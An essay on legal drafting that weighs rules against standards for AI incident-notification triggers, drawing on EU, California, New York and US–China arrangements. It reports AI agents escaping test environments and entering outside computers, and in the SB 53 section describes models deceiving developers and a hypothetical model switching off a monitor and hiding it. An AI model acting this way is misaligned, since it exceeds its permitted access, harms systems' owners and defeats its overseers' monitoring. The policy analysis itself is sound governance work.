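# Rules versus standards in drafting AI emergency notification triggers

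## What an emergency notification duty is and where AI duties stand

An emergency notification duty is a legal or political obligation to inform a government, another state or an international body, within a set time, that something has gone seriously wrong. A 1986 convention sets such a duty for nuclear accidents whose radiation may cross a border, and the International Health Regulations set one for disease outbreaks. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have since written similar duties for developers of advanced AI systems, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

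The trigger of a notification duty is the clause that sets out when the duty applies. A drafter can write it as a rule, which fixes the content in advance, such as any event that causes more than a stated sum in damage, or as a standard, an open test such as "may cause significant transboundary harm", which gets its content only when somebody applies it to an event. In an emergency, a developer's staff only have to establish facts under a rule, but under a standard they also have to make a judgement, and a regulator may later judge differently. The choice is still open for AI, since the United States and China have announced their channel without publishing any trigger for it.

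### The parts of a notification duty

Besides the trigger, a notification duty needs a duty-holder, a deadline, a recipient and a consequence. A weakness in any of these can make a well-drafted trigger ineffective.

The duty-holder is whoever must decide whether an event meets the trigger and, if it does, notify. For a nuclear power station this is clearly the operator, but for AI it is less clear, because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell the product. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries met in London to discuss serious AI incidents. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, an account of the meeting by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, reports that developers understand the model's behaviour, while the companies that deploy it see its effects in the world, and that confidentiality terms in their contracts typically keep each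 from seeing the other's data. If the law puts the duty on a company that cannot see the event, the event can go unreported without anyone breaching the duty.

The starting point of a notification deadline matters at least as much as its length. A 72-hour deadline leaves very little time if it starts when an engineer first sees an odd log entry, but it may end a month after the event if it starts when the company's lawyers conclude that an emergency has occurred.

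The recipient is the office or government that receives the notification, and it needs staff who can understand it. The Future Society says that transparency laws presume regulators have both the expertise to interpret what developers disclose and the legal power to act on it, but that in practice they seldom have both.

Consequence covers what the recipient does with a report and what happens to a duty-holder who fails to file one. The Future Society finds that both the European and the Californian law leave open whether a disclosure should set off regulatory action automatically or simply go on file as evidence. The answer affects how companies interpret the trigger, because the more a report harms the company that files it, the more that company gains by reading the trigger narrowly.

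### From the developer to other states

Suppose a developer's monitoring software flags an agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself, for behaving oddly. Security staff work out what happened. Someone senior, probably advised by a lawyer, compares the event with the trigger in domestic law and notifies the company's own government if the event seems to meet it. Officials there then decide whether the event also meets the separate trigger in whatever arrangement their state has with other states. If they think it does, they notify a contact point abroad, and the foreign government warns the owners of the affected machines if it can find them.

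An event normally has to pass two triggers, each applied by a different duty-holder, before a foreign government hears of it. If each duty-holder correctly spots nine emergencies in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the foreign government learns of about eight in ten (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). The delays also add up. If the developer never reports an event to its own government, even a broad international trigger won't get it reported abroad unless that government finds out some other way. This does happen, since AI incidents now surface mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, according to The Future Society.

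These messages are notifications, not alerts. A notification goes to a named recipient, often in confidence, and starts an assessment. An alert is a declaration to the world by an international body, such as the World Health Organization's declaration of a public health emergency, and it normally comes after the body has weighed the notifications it received. It makes sense to set a lower bar for notifying than for alerting, because officials can quickly dismiss a mistaken notification, while a mistaken alert may change how people travel and what they buy before anyone corrects it. Journalists often call the US–China channel an "alert system", but it would carry notifications from one government to another.

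### Missed events and false alarms

A notification duty can fail through a missed event, which is an emergency the duty-holder does not report, or a false alarm, which is a report of something that turns out not to be an emergency. A false alarm is not necessarily anyone's mistake, because the duty-holder has to act on what it knows at the time.

The experts in London traced much of the trouble to the definition of an incident. Some definitions require proven damage to health, property or rights, while others include near misses and hazards. The Future Society calls the result a "moving boundary". Depending on the wording, a duty leaves out early warning signs or overwhelms the recipient with unimportant reports. The Future Society recommends making reporting compulsory for severe incidents and offering voluntary channels for near misses.

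Missed events and false alarms harm different people. Outsiders bear most of the harm from a missed event, because they could have disconnected a system or changed a password had they known. The duty-holder bears much of the burden of a false alarm, in staff time, bad press and awkward questions from regulators, and the recipient bears the rest. As a hypothetical example, suppose an odd event has a 1 in 20 chance of being a real emergency, which would do $200 million of damage that early notice would prevent. The developer would bear $10 million of that damage, and notifying costs it $1 million. The expected benefit of notifying is $10 million for everyone together but only $500,000 for the developer, so a developer that considers only its own finances stays silent. A penalty for silence narrows the gap, but too heavy a penalty leads developers to report everything, which delays the recipient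 in getting to real emergencies.

Between rival states, a false alarm does further harm because the notifying government reveals something about its models and its failure to control them. Failing to notify is also dangerous. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, so one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports his argument alongside a more hopeful one from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information but warned that distrust could delay even those.

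### The escaped-agent case

Events of the kind that AI notification duties have to deal with have already happened. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, the company found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. In December 2026, Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems, and that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies.

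The escaped-agent case is invented but modelled on those disclosures. An American developer is testing an AI agent inside a closed network. A configuration mistake leaves a route to the internet open, and over a weekend the agent uses it to enter about forty computers belonging to three organisations in two other countries, one of them China. Engineers notice on Monday morning and shut the agent down. Nobody is hurt. The logs record which machines the agent entered but not everything it did there, so nobody can say whether it copied or altered data, or what losses the three organisations will find. By Monday afternoon the developer has to decide whether to tell anyone. The developer, the countries, the number of machines and the gap in the logs are invented, but the agent leaving a test and entering other people's computers comes from what the companies disclosed.

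### Duties at home

Three domestic laws bear on that decision. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and the accompanying code of practice sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

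Reporting deadlines vary widely. If the escaped agent's developer discovered the event on a Monday in 2027 and the event met both American triggers, the report to New York would be due that Thursday and the report to California twelve days later. Neither report goes to the officials who would have to call Beijing. California's goes to a state emergency office, but only the federal government has a channel to China.

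### The channel between the United States and China

The American proposal dates from 20 September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent described a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). In the same report, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said the mechanism would set a precedent that other countries may follow, which is a reason to care how the two governments word it. Bessent presented it as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing had wanted to reopen that subject more consistently than any other. China's state news agency listed AI among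 the topics but did not address the proposal. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that experts saw some room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the rivalry and accusations of AI theft.

The United States and China reached agreement within the week. After President Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own statement the next day. The two texts, quoted together in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match. In both, the countries promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange in or by November, and "a bilateral communication channel". The channel is for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in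 the Chinese one. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found China's one-page statement light on details. The American version had little more detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

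A week later, Bessent was still describing a notification process as something he planned to propose, and said he thought Beijing would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). This is a little puzzling if the leaders had just agreed on one. Bessent may have recorded the interview earlier, but more likely the leaders had agreed to have a communication line and their officials had yet to negotiate what should be sent over it.

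Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said that both governments had settled on a direct line for warning one another of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) gives a closer paraphrase, in which the channel exists so that either nation "can promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models". That sentence has some parts of a notification duty: a notifier, a recipient, a loose deadline ("promptly") and a very open standard ("serious"), but no consequence. It also uses "can" where a duty would use "must", so on the public wording the arrangement is a channel that either government may use, and perhaps not a duty.

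The description of a notifiable event also changed. In September it was an incident that could affect national security. The summit texts contain no test of severity. By November the incident had to be serious and involve the notifying side's own models. These versions can treat the same incident differently. Bessent told Brown about an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Under the November wording, China would have to notify if the incident was serious enough, even though the data was China's and had already reached an American company. Under the September wording, whether the incident was notifiable depends on whose national security counts.

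As of 17 November, EconoTimes reported, neither government had said publicly which incidents are reportable, whose officials would run the channel or how the two sides should act after a warning. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, and it mentions no trigger for the channel. A fourth meeting is due in Miami in December.

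The channel is supposedly for incidents like the escaped agent. Bessent said the September talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents, among other risks, and the model in the case is American. But Washington would have to decide alone whether a case with forty computers entered, no injuries and unknown losses counts as a "serious" incident. It would have only incomplete logs and no published text to consult.

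## What makes a trigger a rule or a standard

Bessent's November description of the US–China channel depends on the word "serious", which is a standard. If the two governments instead agreed to report any case in which an AI agent enters more than 100 computers without permission, they would have a rule.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when they get their content: lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while someone else decides what a standard requires afterwards. His example is a pair of speed laws, one against driving "in excess of 55 miles per hour" and one against driving at an "excessive speed". Under the first, a court only has to find out how fast the car was going, because the legislature has already decided how fast is too fast. Under the second, the court must also decide whether that speed was too fast for that road in that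 weather, so the driver learns the answer after the drive.

Rules can be hard to apply. If a trigger is set at 100 computers, working out whether an agent entered 90 or 110 could take a week of reading logs, but the investigators don't have to decide whether 100 is the right threshold.

Most real laws fall somewhere between a pure rule and a pure standard, and Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, describes the choice as a spectrum. At one end is a speed limit that courts apply without exception. At the other is the duty to act as a "reasonable person" would, which specifies no fact that settles a case. Some tests in the middle list what to consider. For example, a California court listed six characteristics that count against a contract clause excusing negligence but gave them no weights, so judges knew what to consider but in most cases could not determine the answer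 from the list alone. A trigger that required officials to consider the number of computers, the kind of data and the countries affected would be a standard of that sort.

### Complexity, vagueness and binding force

It is easy to mistake rules for simple laws, for precisely worded ones or for strictly binding ones. An example from aviation helps to pull these apart. In 1959 American regulators barred airline pilots from flying past the age of 60. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), imagined a policymaker who wants pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. He put that policy into words in three ways:

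- Nobody may fly a commercial aeroplane after their sixtieth birthday.
- Nobody may fly one if they pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident".
- Nobody may fly one if they fall into a category in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

Diver calls all of these "rules" because he uses the word for any wording an agency adopts. Under Kaplow's test, the age limit and the tables are rules, and "unreasonable risk" is a standard.

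The regulator fixes both the birthday and the tables in advance, though the tables are far more complicated. Standards vary in complexity too. An examiner applying "unreasonable risk" could glance at a pilot's last medical report or spend a month on heart scans and simulator sessions. Diver points out that the single judgement about risk may rest on as many smaller inquiries as the tables contain. An AI trigger can therefore be a rule even if it has forty numbered criteria, and applying the one word "serious" may require a long investigation.

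Vague wording is also a poor guide to whether a trigger is a rule or a standard. Diver imagines everyone in aviation understanding "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60". The words would still look vague, but they would work exactly as the age limit does. A trigger can also contain a precise phrase, such as "more than $1 billion in damage", and still require judgment. If it covers any "foreseeable" risk of such damage, somebody has to decide what was foreseeable.

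How strictly a trigger binds is also a separate choice from whether it is a rule or a standard. Diver mentions a court that made the US broadcasting regulator consider requests for waivers from one of its radio rules. A waiver exempts a station from the rule but doesn't change the rule's content. A drafter could similarly provide that entering more than 100 computers counts as serious unless the developer shows otherwise. The threshold would create only a presumption, but the drafter would still have fixed it in advance. A standard can also bind absolutely, since a developer must report any incident that is in fact serious.

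Diver looked at whether people understand each wording in the same way (transparency), how easily they can apply it to a case (accessibility) and how well the results match the policy (congruence). These qualities can conflict. A ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel would be perfectly transparent but unrelated to safety. The tables might sort safe pilots from unsafe ones very well, but applying them would take a great deal of work.

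Fixing one fault tends to bring back another. If the regulator exempts "reasonably healthy" pilots from the age limit, the exemption is vague. If it exempts pilots who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, the exemption is clear but tests for the wrong thing. Adding a list of factors to "unreasonable risk" helps little until someone specifies how much weight each factor gets.

Diver also sketched a way to measure all this by giving hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who must apply a text, then recording how often they agree with one another and with the drafter, and how long they take. He thought the results would be expensive proxies at best. The exercise would be fairly cheap for an emergency trigger, though, because twenty compliance officers could work through ten invented incidents in an afternoon. The time they took would also matter, since a developer with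 a 72-hour deadline can't spend 60 hours on interpretation.

### Over- and under-inclusion

The age limit is over-inclusive, meaning that it catches people the policy was not meant for, such as healthy 61-year-olds. It is also under-inclusive, because it misses people the policy was meant for, such as a 55-year-old pilot with a failing heart. A trigger of 100 computers would have both faults. It would catch an agent that opened 5,000 idle test machines and did nothing else, and it would miss an agent that entered a single computer controlling a water plant. The escaped agent, with its forty machines, would fall below the threshold regardless of what those machines contained.

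An over-inclusive trigger causes false alarms, and an under-inclusive one misses events that should be reported. Even a trigger that covered exactly the right events would not eliminate either error, because a duty-holder can still get the facts wrong on the first day.

Lawyers usually regard this misfit as inherent in rules. Kaplow objected that this view unfairly compares a simple rule with a complex standard. On his argument, the misfit comes from simplicity, so a simple standard has it too. A more complex rule could take account of what each computer does, what data it holds and how long the agent stayed, and it would cover the water plant. An official who applied "serious" only by counting machines would make the same mistakes as one who applied the 100-computer rule. In principle, drafters could work out in advance how a careful official would decide every case under a standard, then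 write the answers down as a very long rule that fits as well as the standard does.

This seems logically right, but it helps someone drafting an AI trigger less than someone drafting a rule for pilots. Aviation regulators had decades of medical and accident records to build tables from. Nobody writing an AI trigger in 2024 had records of escaped agents, and the effort of imagining such cases beforehand is central to Kaplow's own account of when rules are worth writing. A long rule also has to be usable by a security engineer who has never read it before. The realistic choice in an emergency may be between a simple rule and a standard that tired people apply in a simple way, and it isn't obvious which fits better.

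### Does the distinction hold up?

Legal theorists argued about rules and standards well before Kaplow, and many of them were not mainly concerned with efficiency. Duncan Kennedy, in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976), tied the choice of form to moral outlook. He associated rules with individualism, in which people may pursue their own interests up to a known limit, and standards with altruism, in which they owe some consideration to others. The contrast fits notification rather well. A developer can stop once it has checked a list, but to apply the word "serious" it has to think about what the owners of the forty computers would want to know.

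Pierre Schlag was more sceptical. In *Rules and Standards* (1985) he showed that the stock arguments about the two forms come in opposed pairs. Clear limits let honest people plan, but they also let dishonest people go right up to the limit. Uncertainty deters harmless conduct as well as making wrongdoers cautious. If he is right, a general list of advantages won't settle which form suits AI incidents, and the evidence has to come from how particular duties have worked.

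Frederick Schauer argues in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that whether something is a rule depends on how people treat it. If a restaurant bans dogs because they tend to disturb diners, but the waiter lets in every quiet dog, the restaurant no longer has a rule about dogs, only a policy against disturbance. An engineer who doesn't report the 5,000 idle machines because nobody was in danger treats the number in the statute the same way, and for Schauer a number that people set aside whenever it seems pointless is no longer a rule. This is hard to reconcile with Kaplow's view, which looks at when the drafters did their work, so that a number in a statute remains a rule even if engineers keep second-guessing it.

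There is good evidence that rules and standards come to resemble each other in practice. In 1927 the US Supreme Court held that a driver who could not otherwise be sure that no train was coming had to stop and get out to look. Seven years later the Court required only reasonable caution, because getting out of the car can itself be dangerous. Korobkin describes the same change more generally. A speed limit becomes more like a standard when judges often excuse violations, and a duty to provide "habitable" apartments becomes more like a rule once courts treat the lack of heating as an automatic breach.

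This drift depends on decisions that other people can read, so it is a weaker objection for AI triggers than for landlord law. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency office will publish only anonymised totals and summaries, once a year. New York will do much the same from 2028. A developer can't look up how a competitor's incident turned out, so no public body of decisions like the heating cases can form. Unless regulators publish guidance, a vague word in these laws is likely to stay vague for years.

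### The European "serious incident"

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49) as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms. The death of a person is close to a pure rule, although staff may still dispute what caused the death. Most of the other harms are defined with open-ended terms: "serious harm" to health, "serious harm to property or the environment", and "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". The list also includes the infringement of obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", with no severity threshold. Every item requires harm that has already occurred, so a near miss does not count.

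The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, clarifies some of this. Harm to health is serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital. Disruption is irreversible if physical infrastructure has to be rebuilt or essential records can't be recovered. A rail network that stops for three days and then runs normally would probably not qualify. Damage to property is serious if the property is no longer fit for its intended use. The amount of damage isn't decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The property test is therefore a hybrid trigger, which combines a fixed number with an open test. For a machine that cost €20,000, the minimum is €1,000. It is less clear what the minimum would be for a hospital's patient database, which has no purchase price.

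The Commission took the opposite approach with fundamental rights. Under the Act's text, any infringement triggers the duty to report, however small. The draft limits the duty to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", so that authorities don't receive reports that need no action. The Commission has in effect narrowed a broad trigger by adding a standard.

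The European Commission does not appear to have finalized the guidance. It took comments until 7 November 2025, and its proposal to amend the AI Act later that month still listed the guidance among documents in preparation.

Article 73, which contains the reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical reach is uncertain. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus does not postpone Article 73, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the duty as in force for AI in most regulated products. But the postponed sections include the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk, so a provider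 could argue that Article 73 binds nobody until those provisions apply. The text leaves room for this argument, although it would be an odd result for an article already in force.

The escaped agent's developer would more likely come under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the article's wording, which requires the provider to report possible corrective measures as well as the incident. The definition of a serious incident is the same, but the Commission's draft expressly excludes these models, so its interpretations of "serious" and "irreversible" don't formally apply to them. With nobody hurt, the developer would have to decide whether entering forty computers, and perhaps copying data from them, is serious harm to property. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026)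 argues that a real incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future ones may not be.

### "Critical safety incident" in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines this as any of four kinds of incident, which leave very different amounts of judgement to the developer's staff.

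| Kind of incident | Operative words | What staff must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | "results in death or bodily injury" | Little beyond the facts |
| A catastrophic risk that comes true | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Whether the risk was "foreseeable and material", and how large it was |
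| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | What loss of control means, since the law has no definition of it |
| Deception of the developer, outside tests designed to provoke it | "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | Whether the episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are in its definition of "catastrophic risk", not in this list. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,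 or evades its developer's or user's control. Only the items on catastrophic risk and deception depend on these thresholds, while one injured person is enough for the items on stolen weights and loss of control.

Even where the figures apply, they can leave room for judgment. Suppose a model switches off a monitoring tool and hides the fact, and nobody is harmed. Staff estimate that the chance of a billion-dollar disaster has risen from one in a million to one in 100,000. The risk is ten times higher but still tiny, so staff could reasonably disagree about whether it has "materially increased". The $1 billion figure is fixed, but applying it here requires a forecast, which makes this item a standard.

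The item on catastrophic risk is ambiguous in a different way, because it is unclear whether the harm itself must be catastrophic. An unsupervised AI cyberattack might be capable of doing $2 billion of damage but do only $3 million. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk has materialised only if the harm reaches catastrophic size. But a regulator could argue that the $3 million is harm resulting from such a risk, so the developer should have reported it.

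The escaped agent probably falls outside the Californian list. It injured nobody and left through a route that someone had opened by mistake, and there is no sign that it deceived its developer. Losses at three organisations are unlikely to approach $1 billion.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same list. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it brings key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Act differs most in when the deadline starts. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, while New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support "a reasonable belief" that one has. A developer in New York therefore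 can't postpone the deadline by postponing its conclusion, though "reasonable belief" is another standard that somebody has to apply.

Both states use a rule to decide who must report. The duty applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Lawmakers could set that number because developers can estimate how many operations a model will take before it exists. Lawmakers had no similar quantity to use for incidents that had not yet happened.

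### The duty-holder as first judge

In Kaplow's example, a court decides what "excessive speed" means. It has evidence from both sides and time to think, and its published decision guides later drivers. With a notification standard, the developer is the first to decide what it means, within days or hours and from incomplete logs. Such a duty is self-judging, meaning that its holder decides, at least at first, whether it applies. A regulator may disagree later, but only if it learns of the event.

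On their official forms, California and New York both require a report to include "the reasons the incident qualifies" as a critical safety incident. Neither state requires anything from a developer that concludes an incident does not qualify. If the developer reads the trigger too narrowly, officials who could correct that reading receive no document showing it. Members of the public can report incidents in both states, but they seldom know what happened inside a company's test network.

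Developers can also settle the meaning of a standard before an incident occurs. Both states require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company could state in its framework that it treats any unauthorised entry into outside computers as loss of control. Its engineers would then have a clear definition to work from, even though the legislature left the term open. However, the company that writes the definition also bears the burden of reporting.

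The Commission's draft guidance addresses the time pressure more directly. A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which may well be too short to learn whether the damage is permanent. If that is still unclear at the deadline, the provider should file an initial report. New York's "reasonable belief" standard partly addresses the same problem. In California, a developer may amend a report it has filed but has no duty to file one while it is still unsure whether the incident qualifies.

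## What rules and standards cost when emergencies are rare and varied

Deciding which AI incidents are worth reporting costs money, whether drafters do it once in advance by writing a rule or lawyers and officials do it after each incident by applying a standard. Scholars of law and economics have long compared these costs, and they tend to conclude that standards are cheaper when events are rare and varied. AI emergencies appear to be both, which seems to favour a standard such as "serious" as the trigger.

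Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, compares common and rare hazardous chemicals. Many small businesses dispose of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids in much the same way. A government should study those fluids once and publish the permitted methods, because otherwise each owner would have to work out what is safe, and few could. Other chemicals turn up rarely and in very different circumstances. Studying every way of disposing of them would be mostly wasted effort, since most of the situations will never occur. It may be better to forbid hazardous disposal of these chemicals in general terms and let a court decide what was hazardous if a case comes up.

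Carried over to AI emergencies, the argument rests on five premises:

1. Drafters spend more on writing a rule than on writing a standard, because they have to study possible events beforehand.
2. Duty-holders and officials spend more on each event under a standard, because they have to do that study themselves.
3. Few events will require anyone to apply the trigger.
4. The events will differ so much that work on one is little help with the next.
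5. Rules and standards will catch the same emergencies equally fast, so only the legal costs differ.

Hardly anyone disputes that rules cost more to write and less to apply. The assumptions about frequency, variety and accuracy are shakier.

### Kaplow's inequality

In an appendix to his 1992 article, Kaplow put the comparison into algebra. Let k be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard. Suppose that n actors each take legal advice before they act, and that the advice costs c more under a standard. Each actor then has a probability p of ending up in a case, and a case costs e more to decide under a standard. If decided cases give no guidance for later ones, the rule costs more overall only if

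k > nc + npe

The drafters incur the cost k once, while every term on the right-hand side grows with n. If enough people have to consult a law, a rule will have a lower total cost than a standard.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a precise rule for an AI trigger costs $2 million more to draft and negotiate than the standard "serious". Under the standard, a lawyer's assessment of an incident costs $20,000 more, and officials spend an extra $500,000 deciding whether an event met it. Everyone expects one real emergency over the life of the agreement, and it becomes the only case (so np is 1).

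| Events assessed | Extra cost of advice | Extra cost of deciding the case | Total | Cheaper form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | $0.6 million | Standard |
| 75 | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.0 million | Neither |
| 200 | $4.0 million | $0.5 million | $4.5 million | Rule |

All three rows have the same number of emergencies but different numbers of near-threshold events, which are close enough to the trigger that a developer has to stop and assess them. Developers can therefore consult the trigger often even when emergencies are very rare. A developer whose engineers sent four unusual events a week to the legal department would reach 200 in about a year. Kaplow similarly observes that, in law generally, an activity can be very common even though few cases about it reach the courts, because harm is unlikely or hard to detect, or because disputes are quickly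 settled.

The escaped agent is a near-threshold event, so someone has to decide whether forty computers and an incomplete log make it "serious". They have to pay for that work even if the answer is no.

Who pays also matters, because governments pay for the drafting and developers pay for most of the assessments. In the bottom row of the table, choosing the standard saves governments $1.5 million and costs developers $4 million. Kaplow, citing Diver, raises the possibility that regulators care more about their own costs than about private ones. Negotiators who looked only at their own budgets would choose the standard in every row.

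### Developers who don't take advice

The inequality changes if developers don't consult a lawyer. In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, Posner restates Kaplow's model in words and separates the cases by who learns the law. If nobody learns it under either a rule or a standard, nc drops out and the rule costs more whenever k exceeds npe. With one expected emergency, k is $2 million and npe is $500,000, so the standard costs less however many odd events occur, but only because developers are guessing what the law requires.

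Posner also finds it plausible that people would inform themselves about a rule but not about a standard. The same seems plausible for a small AI company. An engineer can check an incident against ten numbered criteria without help, but interpreting "serious" may take outside counsel that the company would rather not pay for. If so, the legislature has to count better-informed decisions as a benefit of the rule.

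Suppose checking the list costs $1,000 for each of the 200 events, or $200,000 in all. Adding the $2 million for drafting and subtracting the $500,000 saved in deciding the emergency gives the rule a net extra cost of $1.7 million. If early notice of the emergency would prevent $200 million of damage, the rule breaks even if it raises the chance of a report by 0.85 percentage points.

Some of the money spent on assessment also produces useful information. After an agent has escaped, the engineers who read the logs to decide whether to notify also learn which machines it entered, and the owners of those machines need to know. Kaplow notes that when people have to report on their own conduct, a more detailed law leads some of them to gather information only to decide what to report, without behaving any better. That concern is fair for tax returns but weaker here.

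### Variety

Kaplow favors standards when each particular scenario is rare, which can be true even when scenarios are common in total. Suppose the 200 near-threshold events fall into 40 kinds of five events each, and drafters must write a separate $200,000 clause for each kind. The clauses cost $8 million, while the standard still costs $4.5 million, so the standard is again cheaper. If the same events fell into five kinds, the clauses would cost $1 million and the rule would be much cheaper.

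Too few incidents are public for anyone outside the companies to say which of these is closer to the truth. But agents have escaped from tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so at least one kind of incident has recurred. A clause on agents that enter outside computers during testing may already be worth drafting, even if a clause on a stranger kind of failure is not.

Incidents with very different causes can also have the same effects. A clause about deaths covers a death whether an agent interfered with a hospital's systems or a power grid, so drafters need fewer clauses if they write about effects rather than causes. But somebody has to know the effects before applying the clause, and on the Monday after the agent escapes, nobody knows what the three organisations have lost.

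### Waiting for a precedent

The inequality assumes that each decision under the standard helps nobody else. In domestic law it often does help. Kaplow treats a precedent as the partial conversion of a standard into a rule, since later actors can look up the answer. If developers assess m events before the first ruling, q is the probability that a ruling ever comes, and the ruling settles the meaning for good, the rule costs more when

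k > mc + qe

Suppose the ruling is certain to come with the twentieth event. The standard then costs $900,000 ($400,000 for advice and $500,000 for the ruling), which is less than the rule's $2 million even if 180 more events follow.

This makes precedent look cheaper than it is. If officials want the ruling to be as good as a carefully drafted rule, they may have to do the research that the drafters skipped. If the ruling costs $2 million, the standard costs $2.4 million in total, and developers have had to guess until then. Kaplow therefore questions the delay. The best reason to wait is that information arrives in the meantime, but he points out that many tribunals rule with little more information than they had at the start. A government could learn more by commissioning a study than from a single case, and it can revise the rule if the facts change later.

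The delay has helped somewhat with AI, because drafters can now base triggers on real escapes by AI systems. But they learned of those escapes from companies' disclosures, not from rulings on what "serious" means.

Disputes between countries may never lead to rulings. Bodansky (2003), in *Rules and Standards in International Law*, points out that governments usually both make international law and apply it to themselves. Trade and human rights disputes are exceptions, decided by independent panels. Neither government has announced a tribunal for the US–China channel, so m may keep rising with n. Rulings by American state officials would spare other developers the cost of advice only if the officials published them.

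Kaplow mentions that someone can avoid the wait by asking for a decision before acting. This hardly works for notification, because a developer that asks its regulator whether an incident is notifiable has already told the regulator about it. An anonymous or hypothetical question would avoid this, but a regulator could probably guess which company was asking if only a handful of developers train models of that size.

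Published guidance is a better substitute. Kaplow says a vague law works almost like a rule if everybody knows that officials will rely on a particular government study. Two governments could cut the cost of advice without a tribunal by agreeing on thirty worked examples of serious incidents. They would have to pay for drafting the examples, though, and would then be partway to writing a rule.

### Where the numbers would come from

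All of these calculations use invented figures, and Posner doubts that a real legislature could find the actual ones. It would need to know the cost of drafting, the price of advice, the probability of harm when people know the law and when they don't, and several other quantities. A legislature that commissioned research thorough enough to find these figures would often learn what the law should say, and could then write the rule. It could commission a narrower study just to choose between a rule and a standard, but deciding whether that study was worth its cost would raise the same problem, and so on without end.

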